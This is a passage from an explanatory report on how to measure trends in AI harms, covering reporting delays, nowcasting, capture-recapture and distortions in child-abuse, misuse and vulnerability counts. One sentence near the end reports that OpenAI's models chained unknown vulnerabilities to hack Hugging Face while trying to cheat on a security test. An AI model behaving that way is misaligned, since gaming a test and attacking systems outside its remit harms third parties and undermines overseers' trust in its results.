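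Other harms never make the news. Businesses have good reason to keep quiet when an AI system fails. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth that each erosion of privacy or rights is easy to overlook, but they add up to significant harm. Mandatory reporting won't fill this gap soon, because the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious incidents, and neither requires the authorities to publish those reports.

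A decline in one category is as hard to interpret as a rise in the total. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts stories from the OECD's monitor into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some are shrinking. Booth reports that entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Such incidents may have become less common, or editors may have lost interest in them.

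The case for a real increase is stronger for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all entries. A general increase in AI coverage can't explain this shift, because it would leave each category's share unchanged. Greater interest in deepfakes could, and the AI Incident Database (2026) links the number of deepfake scams it records to their prominence in the news.

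Some evidence comes from outside the incident databases. Booth cites an estimate that Grok produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the height of the scandal, a volume impossible before image generators became cheap and widely available. Lawsuits involving generative AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, though the count includes copyright disputes and also depends on lawyers' interest in AI.

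Deepfake fraud has probably increased, because convincing fakes have become much easier to make, but it is less clear how fast. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the trend in deepfake scams but had to leave it unclassified. Fraudsters don't disclose how many people they target, and failed attempts usually go unreported, so there is no good measure of exposure. For harms too common or too private for the news to cover case by case, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of the public and data from the platforms.

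## How can the latest months of an incident count be completed?

An analyst can complete the latest months by measuring how long earlier incidents took to enter the database, then scaling up the recent counts to match. In epidemics, this removes most of the error as long as the delays stay stable. If the delays change, the correction can create a false trend. It also cannot recover incidents that nobody reports. Analysts' corrections for AI incidents are still rough.

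### The reporting triangle

Suppose 100 incidents happen every quarter. Contributors enter 40% of them in the database by the end of the same quarter, 30% in the next quarter, 20% in the one after that and the last 10% a quarter later. At the end of 2026, the year's records look like this:

| Quarter of incident | Same quarter | 1 later | 2 later | 3 later | Count so far | Share normally entered | Completed count |
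|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| April–June | 40 | 30 | 20 | – | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| July–September | 40 | 30 | – | – | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| October–December | 40 | – | – | – | 40 | 40% | 100 |

The four columns of entries form a *reporting triangle*, named after the shape of the filled cells. In the counts so far, incidents appear to fall by 60% during the year. Dividing each count by the share of incidents that contributors normally enter in that time restores the true figure of 100. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes this as turning the triangle into a square.

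The shares come from the triangle. For incidents in the first three quarters, contributors made 120 entries in the quarter the incidents occurred, and the count reached 210 a quarter later, a growth factor of 1.75. In the next step, the count for the first two quarters grew from 140 to 180 (a factor of 1.29), and in the last, the count for the first quarter grew from 90 to 100 (1.11). Multiplying the three factors gives 2.5, which turns the newest count of 40 into 100. The reverse-time method for truncated delays does the same calculation with the reciprocal of each factor.

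Insurers call this method the *chain ladder*. They have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't reported, and *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains that the chain ladder estimates the number of such claims from past reporting patterns. *Nowcast-It*, a guide to a set of nowcasting tools, traces the method's use from insurance to AIDS cases, which could take years to be recorded, and later to Ebola and COVID-19.

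### When entry speeds up

Now suppose that contributors start using automatic news alerts in October and enter 60% of that quarter's incidents straight away. There are still 100 incidents, and the database shows 60 of them. Multiplying 60 by the old factor of 2.5 gives 150, a false rise of 50%. If entry slowed down and contributors entered only 30% straight away, the same factor would give 75, a false fall of 25%.

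The newest count fits both explanations, because 60 entries could be 40% of 150 incidents or 60% of 100. Another quarter of data helps distinguish them. If there were 150 incidents and the delays hadn't changed, contributors would add about 45 more in the next quarter, and the count would grow by a factor of 1.75. If there were 100 and contributors entered another 20% in the second quarter under the faster pattern, they would add only 20, and the count would grow by a factor of 1.33. The slower growth would be a clear warning that the completed count of 150 was too high.

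To run this check, an analyst needs *dated snapshots*, complete copies of the database saved on known dates. If the December snapshot has 60 incidents for the last quarter and the March snapshot has 80 for the same quarter, the difference of 20 goes in the next cell of the triangle. A single current copy with an entry date for each incident is almost as good, but it leaves out entries that editors have since deleted or merged, and it doesn't show changes to the incident dates.

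The analyst should then re-estimate the delays regularly from recent data. The mpox study does this by fitting its model only to the most recent days, going back as far as the longest delay it considers. A short window adapts quickly to a change in the delays but contains fewer cases. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of window length on German COVID-19 data. Halving the amount of past data raised the error score by 8%, and doubling it lowered the score by 6%.

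No method can follow every possible change in delays. Rosinska, Pantazis and colleagues (2018) explain in *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay* that an analyst has to assume that delays are constant, are stable for certain periods, or follow a trend that a regression can describe. In European HIV data, they found that reporting delays changed significantly between 2001 and 2009 in seven of the eight countries they compared. In Portugal, the mean delay fell from 13.1 quarters for cases diagnosed in 2001–03 to 5.6 quarters for those diagnosed in 2007–09. Truncation may explain part of this fall, since 25% of the earlier cases took at least 21 quarters to be reported and the later cases had less time to be reported.

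Some countries also held what Rosinska and colleagues call "cleaning events", when staff searched for old unreported cases and entered them in a batch. A growth factor calculated just after such an event will be too large, because the batch is counted as normal late reporting. An editor who works through old news stories could have the same effect on an AI incident database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the top seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so a change in one person's habits could noticeably change its reporting delays.

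The method's predictions can be wrong even in insurance, where it has long been used. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) applied the chain ladder to insurance data from 1988–97 and compared the predictions with actual payments over the next ten years. The median portfolio paid out only 70% of the predicted amount. Changes in how claims developed in the late 1990s could explain the gap, though the test can't separate them from ordinary variation.

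### How uncertain is the newest quarter?

The usual model treats each cell of the triangle as a random count:

n(t, d) ~ Poisson(λ(t) × p(d))

Here n(t, d) is the number of incidents from quarter t that enter the database after d quarters, λ(t) is the expected number of incidents in quarter t, and p(d) is the share with that delay. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events. Equivalently, the quarter's total follows a Poisson distribution, and a multinomial distribution then divides that total among the possible delays, as if a weighted die were rolled for each incident. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) describes the negative binomial distribution as a common alternative for counts that vary more than the Poisson allows. AI incident counts probably do, since one scandal can produce many entries.

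If N is the completed count and F is the share entered so far, the Poisson model gives

standard error = √(N × (1 − F) / F)

In the worked example, the 95% range is about 93–107 for the quarter that is 90% complete, 87–113 for the one that is 70% complete, and 76–124 for the newest quarter. These ranges assume the analyst knows the shares exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The example is similar in size to the AI Incident Database, which has 362 incidents for 2025, or about 90 a quarter. A rise of 55% a year is about 12% a quarter, which is far too small to see when the newest quarter's count is uncertain by 25% in either direction.

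Actual AI incident data could be less complete than this. The 170-day mean delay for self-driving incidents, from the first section, is a rough guide. If all incidents had exponentially distributed delays with that mean, only about 23% of a quarter's incidents would be in the database when the quarter ended. The analyst would have to multiply the count by 4.4, and the 95% range would extend almost 40% either way.

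Counts for small categories are even harder to complete, because contributors may not yet have entered any incidents of some type for the latest quarter, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Johnson and colleagues had to add a special adjustment for this case.

### How well does nowcasting work in epidemics?

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) is the best test. They published their evaluation plan in advance, then collected daily estimates from eight models between November 2021 and April 2022. Germany counted hospital patients by the date their positive test was reported, so each day's figure kept growing for weeks, and the first published value contained only 50–60% of the eventual total.

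Most of the models reduced the error of the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%, and the best one by about 90%. This is strong evidence because the teams made their estimates in real time, before they knew the final figures. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) reports that a similar method detected the start of Brazil's 2017 season of severe respiratory illness after one week, while the official counts took three weeks to show it.

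The German models estimated uncertainty less well, and almost all gave ranges that were too narrow. The two best-calibrated models based their ranges on the errors in their past estimates, rather than on a formula alone. Johnson and colleagues also use this approach, and 96% of the final values fell within their 95% ranges. An analyst of AI incidents could do the same by treating each old snapshot as the latest, completing its counts and comparing the results with the counts recorded later.

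Sudden changes in reporting caused the worst failures. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and the estimates came out much too low. In January 2022, officials in Bremen removed some faulty entries, which left the previous day's estimates too high. Most teams also ignored delays longer than about 40 days, which made their estimates slightly too low, because late reports were still adding more than 3% to the totals after 70 days.

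An analyst can avoid a delay model by comparing only the first count for each period. In the worked example, the count at the end of each quarter was always 40, which correctly shows no trend. The German government used first-day figures in a similar way when it set thresholds for pandemic restrictions. This method needs snapshots and, like the correction, fails when entry speeds up. It is also a poor way to compare places. More than 75% of the eventual total was available on the first day in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony, so the same first figure could lead to very different final ones.

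### Corrections for AI incident counts

In January 2026, a project that began at a hackathon used the AI Incident Database to forecast that the yearly number of recorded AI incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. It corrected the unfinished latest year with a "year-to-date" adjustment, which scales up a partial count according to the typical monthly pattern. The developers called this a pragmatic fix and listed measuring the actual reporting delay as future work.

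The result of such an adjustment depends on where the typical pattern comes from. Suppose it is the end of September in the worked example, and the database holds 200 incidents: 90 from the first quarter, 70 from the second and 40 from the third. In earlier years, whose records are now complete, 75% of incidents happened by the end of September. Dividing 200 by 0.75 gives 267 for the year, but the true total will be 400. The adjustment accounts for the three months still to come but not for late entries from the first nine months. An analyst with snapshots from earlier Septembers would see that the database normally holds only half of the year's eventual total by then, and would divide 200 by 0.5 to get 400.

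An error in this adjustment could have a large effect on the forecast, because the project gives recent years extra weight so that the model can respond to an acceleration. If the adjustment misses late entries, the count for the latest year would be too low, which would make the forecast too low as well.

A full triangle requires both the date each incident happened and the date it first entered the database. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, the repository of incidents and controversies, record the incident date. The 170-day estimate shows that researchers can also work out the delay for at least some incidents in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can record the missing entry dates from now on by saving a copy of the database every month and noting which incident numbers are new.

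The publication date of the first news report would also be useful, because it splits the delay into the time from incident to news and the time from news to database. If only the second falls, contributors are working faster. If the first falls, journalists are finding incidents sooner.

The OECD's monitor is harder to use. Mengesha and colleagues found that it has no bulk download, so they had to combine batches of up to 100 search results. Because the monitor has a four-day limit on merging articles, entries that look like late reports in the triangle could also be duplicates of older incidents, which would make the growth factor too large.

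Some AI incidents take years to come to light, so it makes sense to estimate how many will enter the database within a fixed time, such as one year, rather than how many ever will. Wolffram and colleagues concluded that such a target would have been better for their own study, because it gives every date the same time for corrections.

### Incidents that nobody reports

A reporting triangle can only predict how many incidents will eventually enter the database. If 1,000 harms happen each quarter and contributors eventually record 100 of them, a perfect nowcast gives 100. If better news coverage raises the recorded share from 10% to 15%, a perfect nowcast gives 150, even though there are still 1,000 harms.

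*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the fish in a second catch are marked. Public health researchers use it to count cases of disease, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites applications to cancer, tuberculosis and HIV.

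Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 150, and 60 are in both. A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 500:

estimated total = (number in A × number in B) / number in both

The two databases together hold 290 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 210 are in neither.

This assumes the two lists are independent, meaning being in B doesn't make an incident more likely to be in A. AI incident databases almost certainly violate this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. Both are likely to include harms that make headlines and miss those that don't.

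In the next example, there are 200 prominent incidents and 800 obscure ones. Each database independently records 60% of the prominent ones and 5% of the obscure ones.

| Kind of incident | True number | In A | In B | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 200 |
| Obscure | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 800 |
| All together | 1,000 | 160 | 160 | 74 | 346 |

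The combined estimate is barely a third of the true number of incidents, even though neither database copies from the other. Separate estimates for each kind of incident are correct, but the one for obscure incidents depends on just two matches. If there had by chance been only one, the estimate would be 1,600. If neither database could ever record some kind of harm, the omission couldn't be detected from their overlap.

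Changes in overlap can also create a false trend. If B's editors started checking A for new cases and the overlap grew from 74 to 100 while both lists stayed the same size, the estimated total would fall from 346 to 256. Missed matches make the estimate too high. In the earlier example, an analyst who recognised only 45 of the 60 shared incidents would estimate a total of 667 instead of 500.

Counts of particular harms may be too small to use. Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm search for 2025 left only six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. If all three of the OECD cases were among the six, the estimated total would be 6. If only one was, the estimate would be 18, and if none was, the total could not be estimated.

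A third list from a different kind of source, such as court records, would help an analyst detect some of the dependence. Company filings are unsuitable because they don't record individual incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to the US financial regulator, but can match them only by type of risk. A match therefore shows only that the company mentioned that type of risk.

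The method may work better on records that developers design for it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and sets out six conditions for using it, but tests it only on synthetic data.

### Bounds on the true trend

When nobody knows the recorded share, an analyst can still calculate what range of trends is possible:

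true growth = recorded growth × (recorded share in the first year / recorded share in the second year)

The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. Suppose we know only that the database captured between 5% and 20% of harms in each year. Then the share captured could have quadrupled or fallen by three quarters, so the true number of harms could have fallen by 61% or grown more than sixfold.

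If we don't know the share itself but have good reason to believe that it changed by no more than a quarter in either direction, the true growth is between 24% and 107%, so harm must have risen. Bounding the change in the recorded share is therefore much more useful than estimating its level.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends the economist Charles Manski's general version of this approach for research that uses AI incident databases. The method gives the full range of answers consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, and that range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. The paper doesn't calculate bounds for any real incidents.

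Without an assumption about reporting, the counts are only minimums. Mengesha and colleagues treat them this way, reasoning that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably understates the total. But two minimums can't establish a trend, because at least 233 harms in one year and at least 362 in the next could mean a rise, a fall or no change.

The best way to narrow the bounds is to measure the recorded share for a kind of incident that has a more complete official record. In the United States, for example, companies must report certain self-driving crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety agency. An analyst could check what share of these crashes also appears in the AI Incident Database each year. If the share rose from 10% to 12%, the database's count of such crashes would rise by 20% even if the actual number stayed the same. The result might not apply to deepfakes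 or chatbots, since journalists can lose interest in one kind of AI failure while becoming more interested in another.

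## How do changes of source and effort distort misuse and vulnerability reports?

A count can rise several-fold because one organisation has started looking, or because many are looking harder. US reports of AI-linked child sexual abuse material rose 22-fold in 2025, but only 6- to 11-fold excluding those from Amazon, which was scanning its models' training data. Abuse involving AI has very probably grown, but these reports can't show how fast. The misuse cases that AI companies choose to publish can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse. The record numbers of serious software vulnerabilities disclosed in mid-2026 are good evidence that people and AI models are finding more flaws, but not that attackers are exploiting more of them.

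### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that makes the reports available to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

An account called Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate in a letter that it scans public web data for known abuse material before training its models. Its scanning tool compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and Amazon set it to accept loose matches so that it would miss as little as possible. Human reviewers found that 99.6% of the 1,098,047 matches were false. Amazon retracted those reports, leaving 4,376. *Amazon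 found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Amazon said none of the material was AI-generated.

These reports looked like AI-generated abuse because NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for AI-made images, for text requests to a chatbot, for real images that someone uploads to an AI tool, and for real images found in training data. In July 2025, The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg's investigation six months later.

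A fair comparison excludes Amazon's reports from both years. Pfefferkorn gives 30,759 reports from Amazon AI Services for 2024, but it isn't clear how many of them NCMEC included in its AI-related total for that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related reports | 67,000 | 1.5 million | × 22 |
| Without Amazon, if the 2024 total included none of its reports | 67,000 | 400,000 | × 6 |
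| Without Amazon, if the 2024 total included all of its reports | 36,000 | 400,000 | × 11 |

Either way, Amazon accounts for about three quarters of the jump. Growth since 2023 is even harder to interpret, because NCMEC added the option to flag files as AI-generated only in October of that year.

### What the other 400,000 reports contain

NCMEC sorts most of the remaining reports by how AI was involved.

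| AI's role | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users engaged with or altered an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Users generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Companies found abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Other, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

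These categories add up to only 330,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* says that NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, which is about what the last row would show if it included the missing 70,000. So AI's role is unknown in about half of the reports that remain after Amazon's are removed.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* highlights 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. This figure is the sum of the first three rows, and four fifths of it comes from the first. Some of those cases could be familiar crimes on a new kind of service. Uploading a known abuse image to a chatbot adds to the AI-related total, but uploading it to a photo-storage site doesn't. As more people use AI tools for everyday tasks, the total will rise even if the number of offenders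 stays the same.

The box also misses much of the AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had flagged just over 11,000. A series based on the staff's labels would measure such material better, as long as the staff kept reviewing a similar share of files.

Some of the reaction to the Amazon story overcorrected. Pfefferkorn concluded that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it are "very low-volume". She relied partly on an NCMEC official's remark that companies other than Amazon sent very small volumes of AI-related reports. But OpenAI alone had filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published two months after the letter, gives the figures that leave 400,000 reports when Amazon's are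 excluded. The official may have been thinking only of reports about training data.

### Why OpenAI's reports rose

OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 79 times as many in the first half of 2025. In *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a spokesperson attributes the rise to investment in the company's capacity to review and act on reports towards the end of 2024, more products that accept images, and more users. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, so reports per user rose about 20-fold. That rise must come from some combination of extra reviewing, image uploads and more frequent abuse.

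Only the first of these reasons is purely a matter of looking harder. Growth in users adds real cases, even if each user is no more likely to offend. Image uploads add real cases by letting people do something they couldn't do before, and they also make cases easier to find by giving the company files it can check automatically.

Report totals also depend on the unit of counting. OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Amazon reported 21,437 images from its photo-storage service in 2025, from 3,069 accounts. At that ratio, a company that switched from one report per account to one per image would appear to have a sevenfold rise.

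OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, after 79-fold growth the year before. A one-off change in products and reviewing, on top of steadier growth in use, would produce this pattern. There is no obvious reason why abuse itself would have grown this way.

A change in reporting can be large enough to explain the whole pattern. In 2024, the US REPORT Act required companies to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse material. Online platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes this 12-fold rise to the law and considers the new figure more realistic, so the old one was probably far too low. Excluding Amazon's reports, AI-related reports grew no more than 12-fold.

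### The 2026 figures so far

NCMEC released its 2025 totals at the end of March 2026, so a full count for 2026 is unlikely before spring 2027. Partial figures suggest an increase. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for the AI company xAI, told the Senate that xAI had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026, about three times as many per day. But NCMEC had complained that the company's reports lacked details, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* says that xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information. It had done so for 28,255 users by 10 January. If the totals count resubmitted reports as new, they count many cases twice.

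*Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, published by the senator's office, gives NCMEC's figures for reports of AI-generated abuse material in Georgia. There were 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first quarter of 2026, almost nine times the previous year's quarterly average. Some of this rise may reflect better location data, because NCMEC can send a report to a state only if it knows where the user was. More than 90% of xAI's reports originally had too little information for the police to act on, and in 2026 the company began adding internet addresses that reveal a user's location.

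A rough calculation shows that better location data could account for most of the increase in Georgia. At its early 2026 rate, xAI would have filed about 100,000 reports in the first quarter. If 9% of them concerned people in the United States, as for the CyberTipline as a whole, and Georgia had about 3% of those, in line with its population, the state would have received nearly 300. The calculation doesn't prove that better location data caused the jump, because a smaller share of xAI's reports may concern people in the United States, or most may concern other kinds of material. But anyone quoting the Georgia figures should rule out this explanation first.

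A separate British series also rose. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. This is better evidence of a real increase because Amazon's scanning, xAI's resubmissions and NCMEC's tick box can't have affected it, though the foundation may also have searched harder.

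The American total for 2026 may well fall. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* reports that people at Amazon now review each match from the public web before the company files a report. If Amazon files 5,000 reports in 2026 and reports from everyone else double to 800,000, the total will drop from 1.5 million to 805,000. A chart of the total would make AI-related abuse look as if it had fallen by nearly half.

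### Banned accounts and published cases

AI companies also publish two kinds of information about other misuse, such as fraud, hacking and propaganda. Counts of enforcement actions, such as Anthropic's figures for banned accounts, cover a fixed period. Threat reports describe selected campaigns in detail, for example how a hacking group used a model to write malicious code. OpenAI began publishing such reports in early 2024, and Anthropic and Google followed in 2025. The reports appear every few months, but not on a strict schedule.

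The number of bans depends as much on the company as on its users:

bans = abusive accounts × share detected × share of those that the rules prohibit + mistaken bans

More spending on detection raises the second factor, and a new rule raises the third. A looser threshold raises both the share detected and the number of mistakes. As Amazon found, the mistakes can outnumber the real cases by 250 to 1.

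Better detection raises ban counts even more when banned people return. Suppose 10,000 people abuse a service every year, and half of those the company bans open one more account and continue. If the company detects 30% of abusive accounts, it bans 3,000 the first time and 450 of the 1,500 that return, for a total of 3,450. If it detects 60%, it bans 6,000 and then 1,800 of the 3,000 that return, for a total of 7,800. Doubling the detection rate multiplies the number of bans by about 2.3, with no change in the number of offenders.

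Better safeguards can lower the number of banned accounts even if just as many people try to misuse the service. If a company blocks suspicious people when they sign up, they never have accounts to ban. OpenAI says it immediately bans accounts that upload or request child abuse material. The number of these bans would also fall if offenders moved to another company's model and continued the abuse there.

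Threat reports are even less suitable for measuring a trend. Calculating a rate requires a count of all the cases that meet some rule and a measure of exposure, and a selection of interesting cases provides neither. Suppose a company writes up about ten campaigns per report. If it publishes two reports one year and four the next, the number of published campaigns doubles, whatever happened to misuse. If it publishes two every year, the count stays at about twenty even if misuse grows tenfold.

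Published cases can also appear to grow more serious when the underlying campaigns have not. If a company detects 100 campaigns one year and 1,000 the next, and publishes the worst ten each time, readers see the top 10% and then the top 1%. If severity follows the same normal distribution in both years, the average published case rises from 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. This is the same effect as the lucky record-holder on METR's chart, except that here the severity of each case is real and only the trend is false.

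A single well-documented report still proves that a kind of misuse is possible, and its details help others defend against it. The report also gives a latest possible date for the first occurrence, though an earlier case could have gone undetected or unpublished.

A company could measure the rate of misuse by checking a random sample of conversations every quarter by the same rule. This takes little work for common kinds of misuse. If one conversation in a thousand is abusive, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases, with a 95% range of roughly 80 to 120. If only one in a million is abusive, the company would need to check three million conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. It would have to use an automatic classifier for that, and either keep the classifier fixed or measure how each new version differs from the last.

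### The surge in disclosed vulnerabilities

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI began programmes to secure important software with their strongest models before attackers had similar ones. The number of CVEs rated high or critical then rose to record levels.

Epoch AI tracks serious CVEs published by a fixed list of 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. They published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement was about 490, so June's count was more than three times that and July's was about five times.

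Epoch AI uses a fixed list of organisations to keep out noisy submissions from less reputable sources. The list also prevents new contributors from causing a surge in its series, as security companies specialising in WordPress plugins did in the full CVE catalogue in 2024. But it doesn't hold constant how hard each organisation looks for bugs or how many outsiders report bugs to it. An organisation's count would also rise if it began giving separate CVE numbers to flaws that it used to group under one.

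The figures also change after publication, because organisations add and revise severity ratings. Epoch AI first put the old record at about 440, and revisions raised it to 490. With the earlier figure, July's total would have been 5.7 times the record instead of 5.1. Comparing new figures with old ones can also understate the increase, because the 2025 figures have had months to grow, while those for June and July 2026 are new. If July's count grows by 11%, as the old record did, it will reach almost 2,800.

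### More effort or more ability?

The number of flaws found equals search effort multiplied by yield, the number found per unit of effort. If search effort tripled, July's fivefold rise over the old record means that yield rose by a factor of about 1.7, but if effort also grew fivefold, yield didn't change. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that finding flaws has become easier, but accepts that greater interest in looking may have caused part of the spike.

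The effects of ability and effort are hard to separate because better models attract more effort. A company that learns a model can find serious flaws cheaply will run it on much more code. Experiments with a fixed budget, like the comparison of Anthropic's models on the same Firefox patches, measure ability directly. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's report that its models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. This incident shows that the ability exists, but one incident is not enough to estimate a rate.

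Disclosure also lags behind discovery. Anthropic says its programme, Project Glasswing, has identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. That is far more than the 21 organisations published in June and July combined. Not all of them will end up in these organisations' CVEs, but those that do could keep monthly counts high for some time after the searching slows down.

The count may eventually fall even if AI has not become worse at finding bugs. Suppose a body of software has 10,000 serious flaws and no new ones appear. If searchers find 5% of the remaining flaws each month, they find 500 in the first month. If better tools raise that rate to 25%, they find 2,500 in the first month, 1,875 in the second and only 445 in the seventh. The count falls because fewer flaws remain, although the searchers are still finding them at five times the original rate.

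Counts of disclosed vulnerabilities don't measure attacks. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit soon after publication barely changed in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's data. A surge in disclosures can make attackers look less active. If the number of CVEs grows fivefold while attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share falls by 80%, though users are no safer. More disclosures could still lead to more attacks later, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, and many users install patches late.

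### Repairing a broken series

A *fixed panel* includes only sources that report in every period. Suppose ten companies file 100 reports each in one year and 120 each in the next. Five new companies start reporting in the second year and file 200 each. The overall total rises by 120%, from 1,000 to 2,200, but the panel's total rises by only 20%. The panel gives a better estimate of the trend among established companies. However, it would miss a real increase if the new companies run services where abuse is especially common, so an analyst should plot the newcomers separately instead of discarding them.

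*Leaving out one source at a time* and recalculating the growth shows whether a trend depends on any single source. The growth in NCMEC's AI-related reports changes drastically without Amazon. Epoch AI's series is harder to overturn this way. July's count is about 2,000 above the old record, so one organisation could explain the whole excess only if it had published four fifths of that month's serious CVEs. Epoch AI publishes the counts by organisation, so anyone can check.

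Leaving out one large source at a time can miss the combined effect of two, which is why Trout and colleagues also left out two data series at a time when they compared AI incidents with use. Without Amazon, 400,000 reports remain for 2025, and xAI filed about a third as many that year. If NCMEC counted all of xAI's reports as AI-related and xAI had filed none in 2024, leaving out both companies would reduce the growth in 2025 to between 4- and 7-fold.

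Subtracting company figures from the total works only if every figure follows the same counting rules. For the first half of 2025, subtracting Amazon's 380,000 reports and OpenAI's 75,027 from the original total of 485,000 leaves about 30,000 from everyone else. But NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) later gave the total as 440,419, which leaves about −15,000. Perhaps Amazon's figure had also come down, or NCMEC didn't classify all of OpenAI's reports as AI-related. An analyst should ask NCMEC for the total by company, from a single copy of the data, instead of combining figures from different announcements.

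When a source changes its method, an *overlap period* makes it possible to connect the two parts of the series. The source runs the old and new methods on the same material for a while, and the analyst rescales the old counts:

adjusted old count = old count × (new method's count / old method's count during the overlap)

Amazon's 2025 reports can be used to adjust its 2024 count, because an automatic tool and human reviewers both assessed the same 2025 matches. The tool produced 1,098,047 reports, and human review left 4,376, or about 0.4%. If the tool was wrong equally often in 2024, its 30,759 reports for that year would shrink to about 120. This is only an estimate, because the tool's settings or the data may have changed between the two years.

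The review doesn't yet make the 2025 and 2026 figures comparable, because Amazon has also changed its detection tool. To compare them, the company would have to run the new tool on a sample of the data it scanned in 2025. AI companies could do the same for misuse by running each new classifier on stored conversations from the previous year, if their privacy rules allow it. The period covered by both methods should be long enough to include a reasonable number of cases, because with only ten cases under each method, the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

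If the old and new series don't overlap and nobody can reconstruct an overlap, the chart should show a gap labelled with the date and reason, and the analyst should fit a separate trend to each side. A chart of NCMEC's AI-related reports would need a break in October 2023, when the option to flag AI-generated files appeared, and another in 2026, when Amazon introduced human review. It will probably need a third, because NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is rebuilding its reporting system to record more detail. Separate boxes for AI-made images, uploads and training data would make the figures far more useful, but NCMEC would have to collect the old tick box as well for a year to keep the series comparable.

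## How can a real acceleration be told from a false one?

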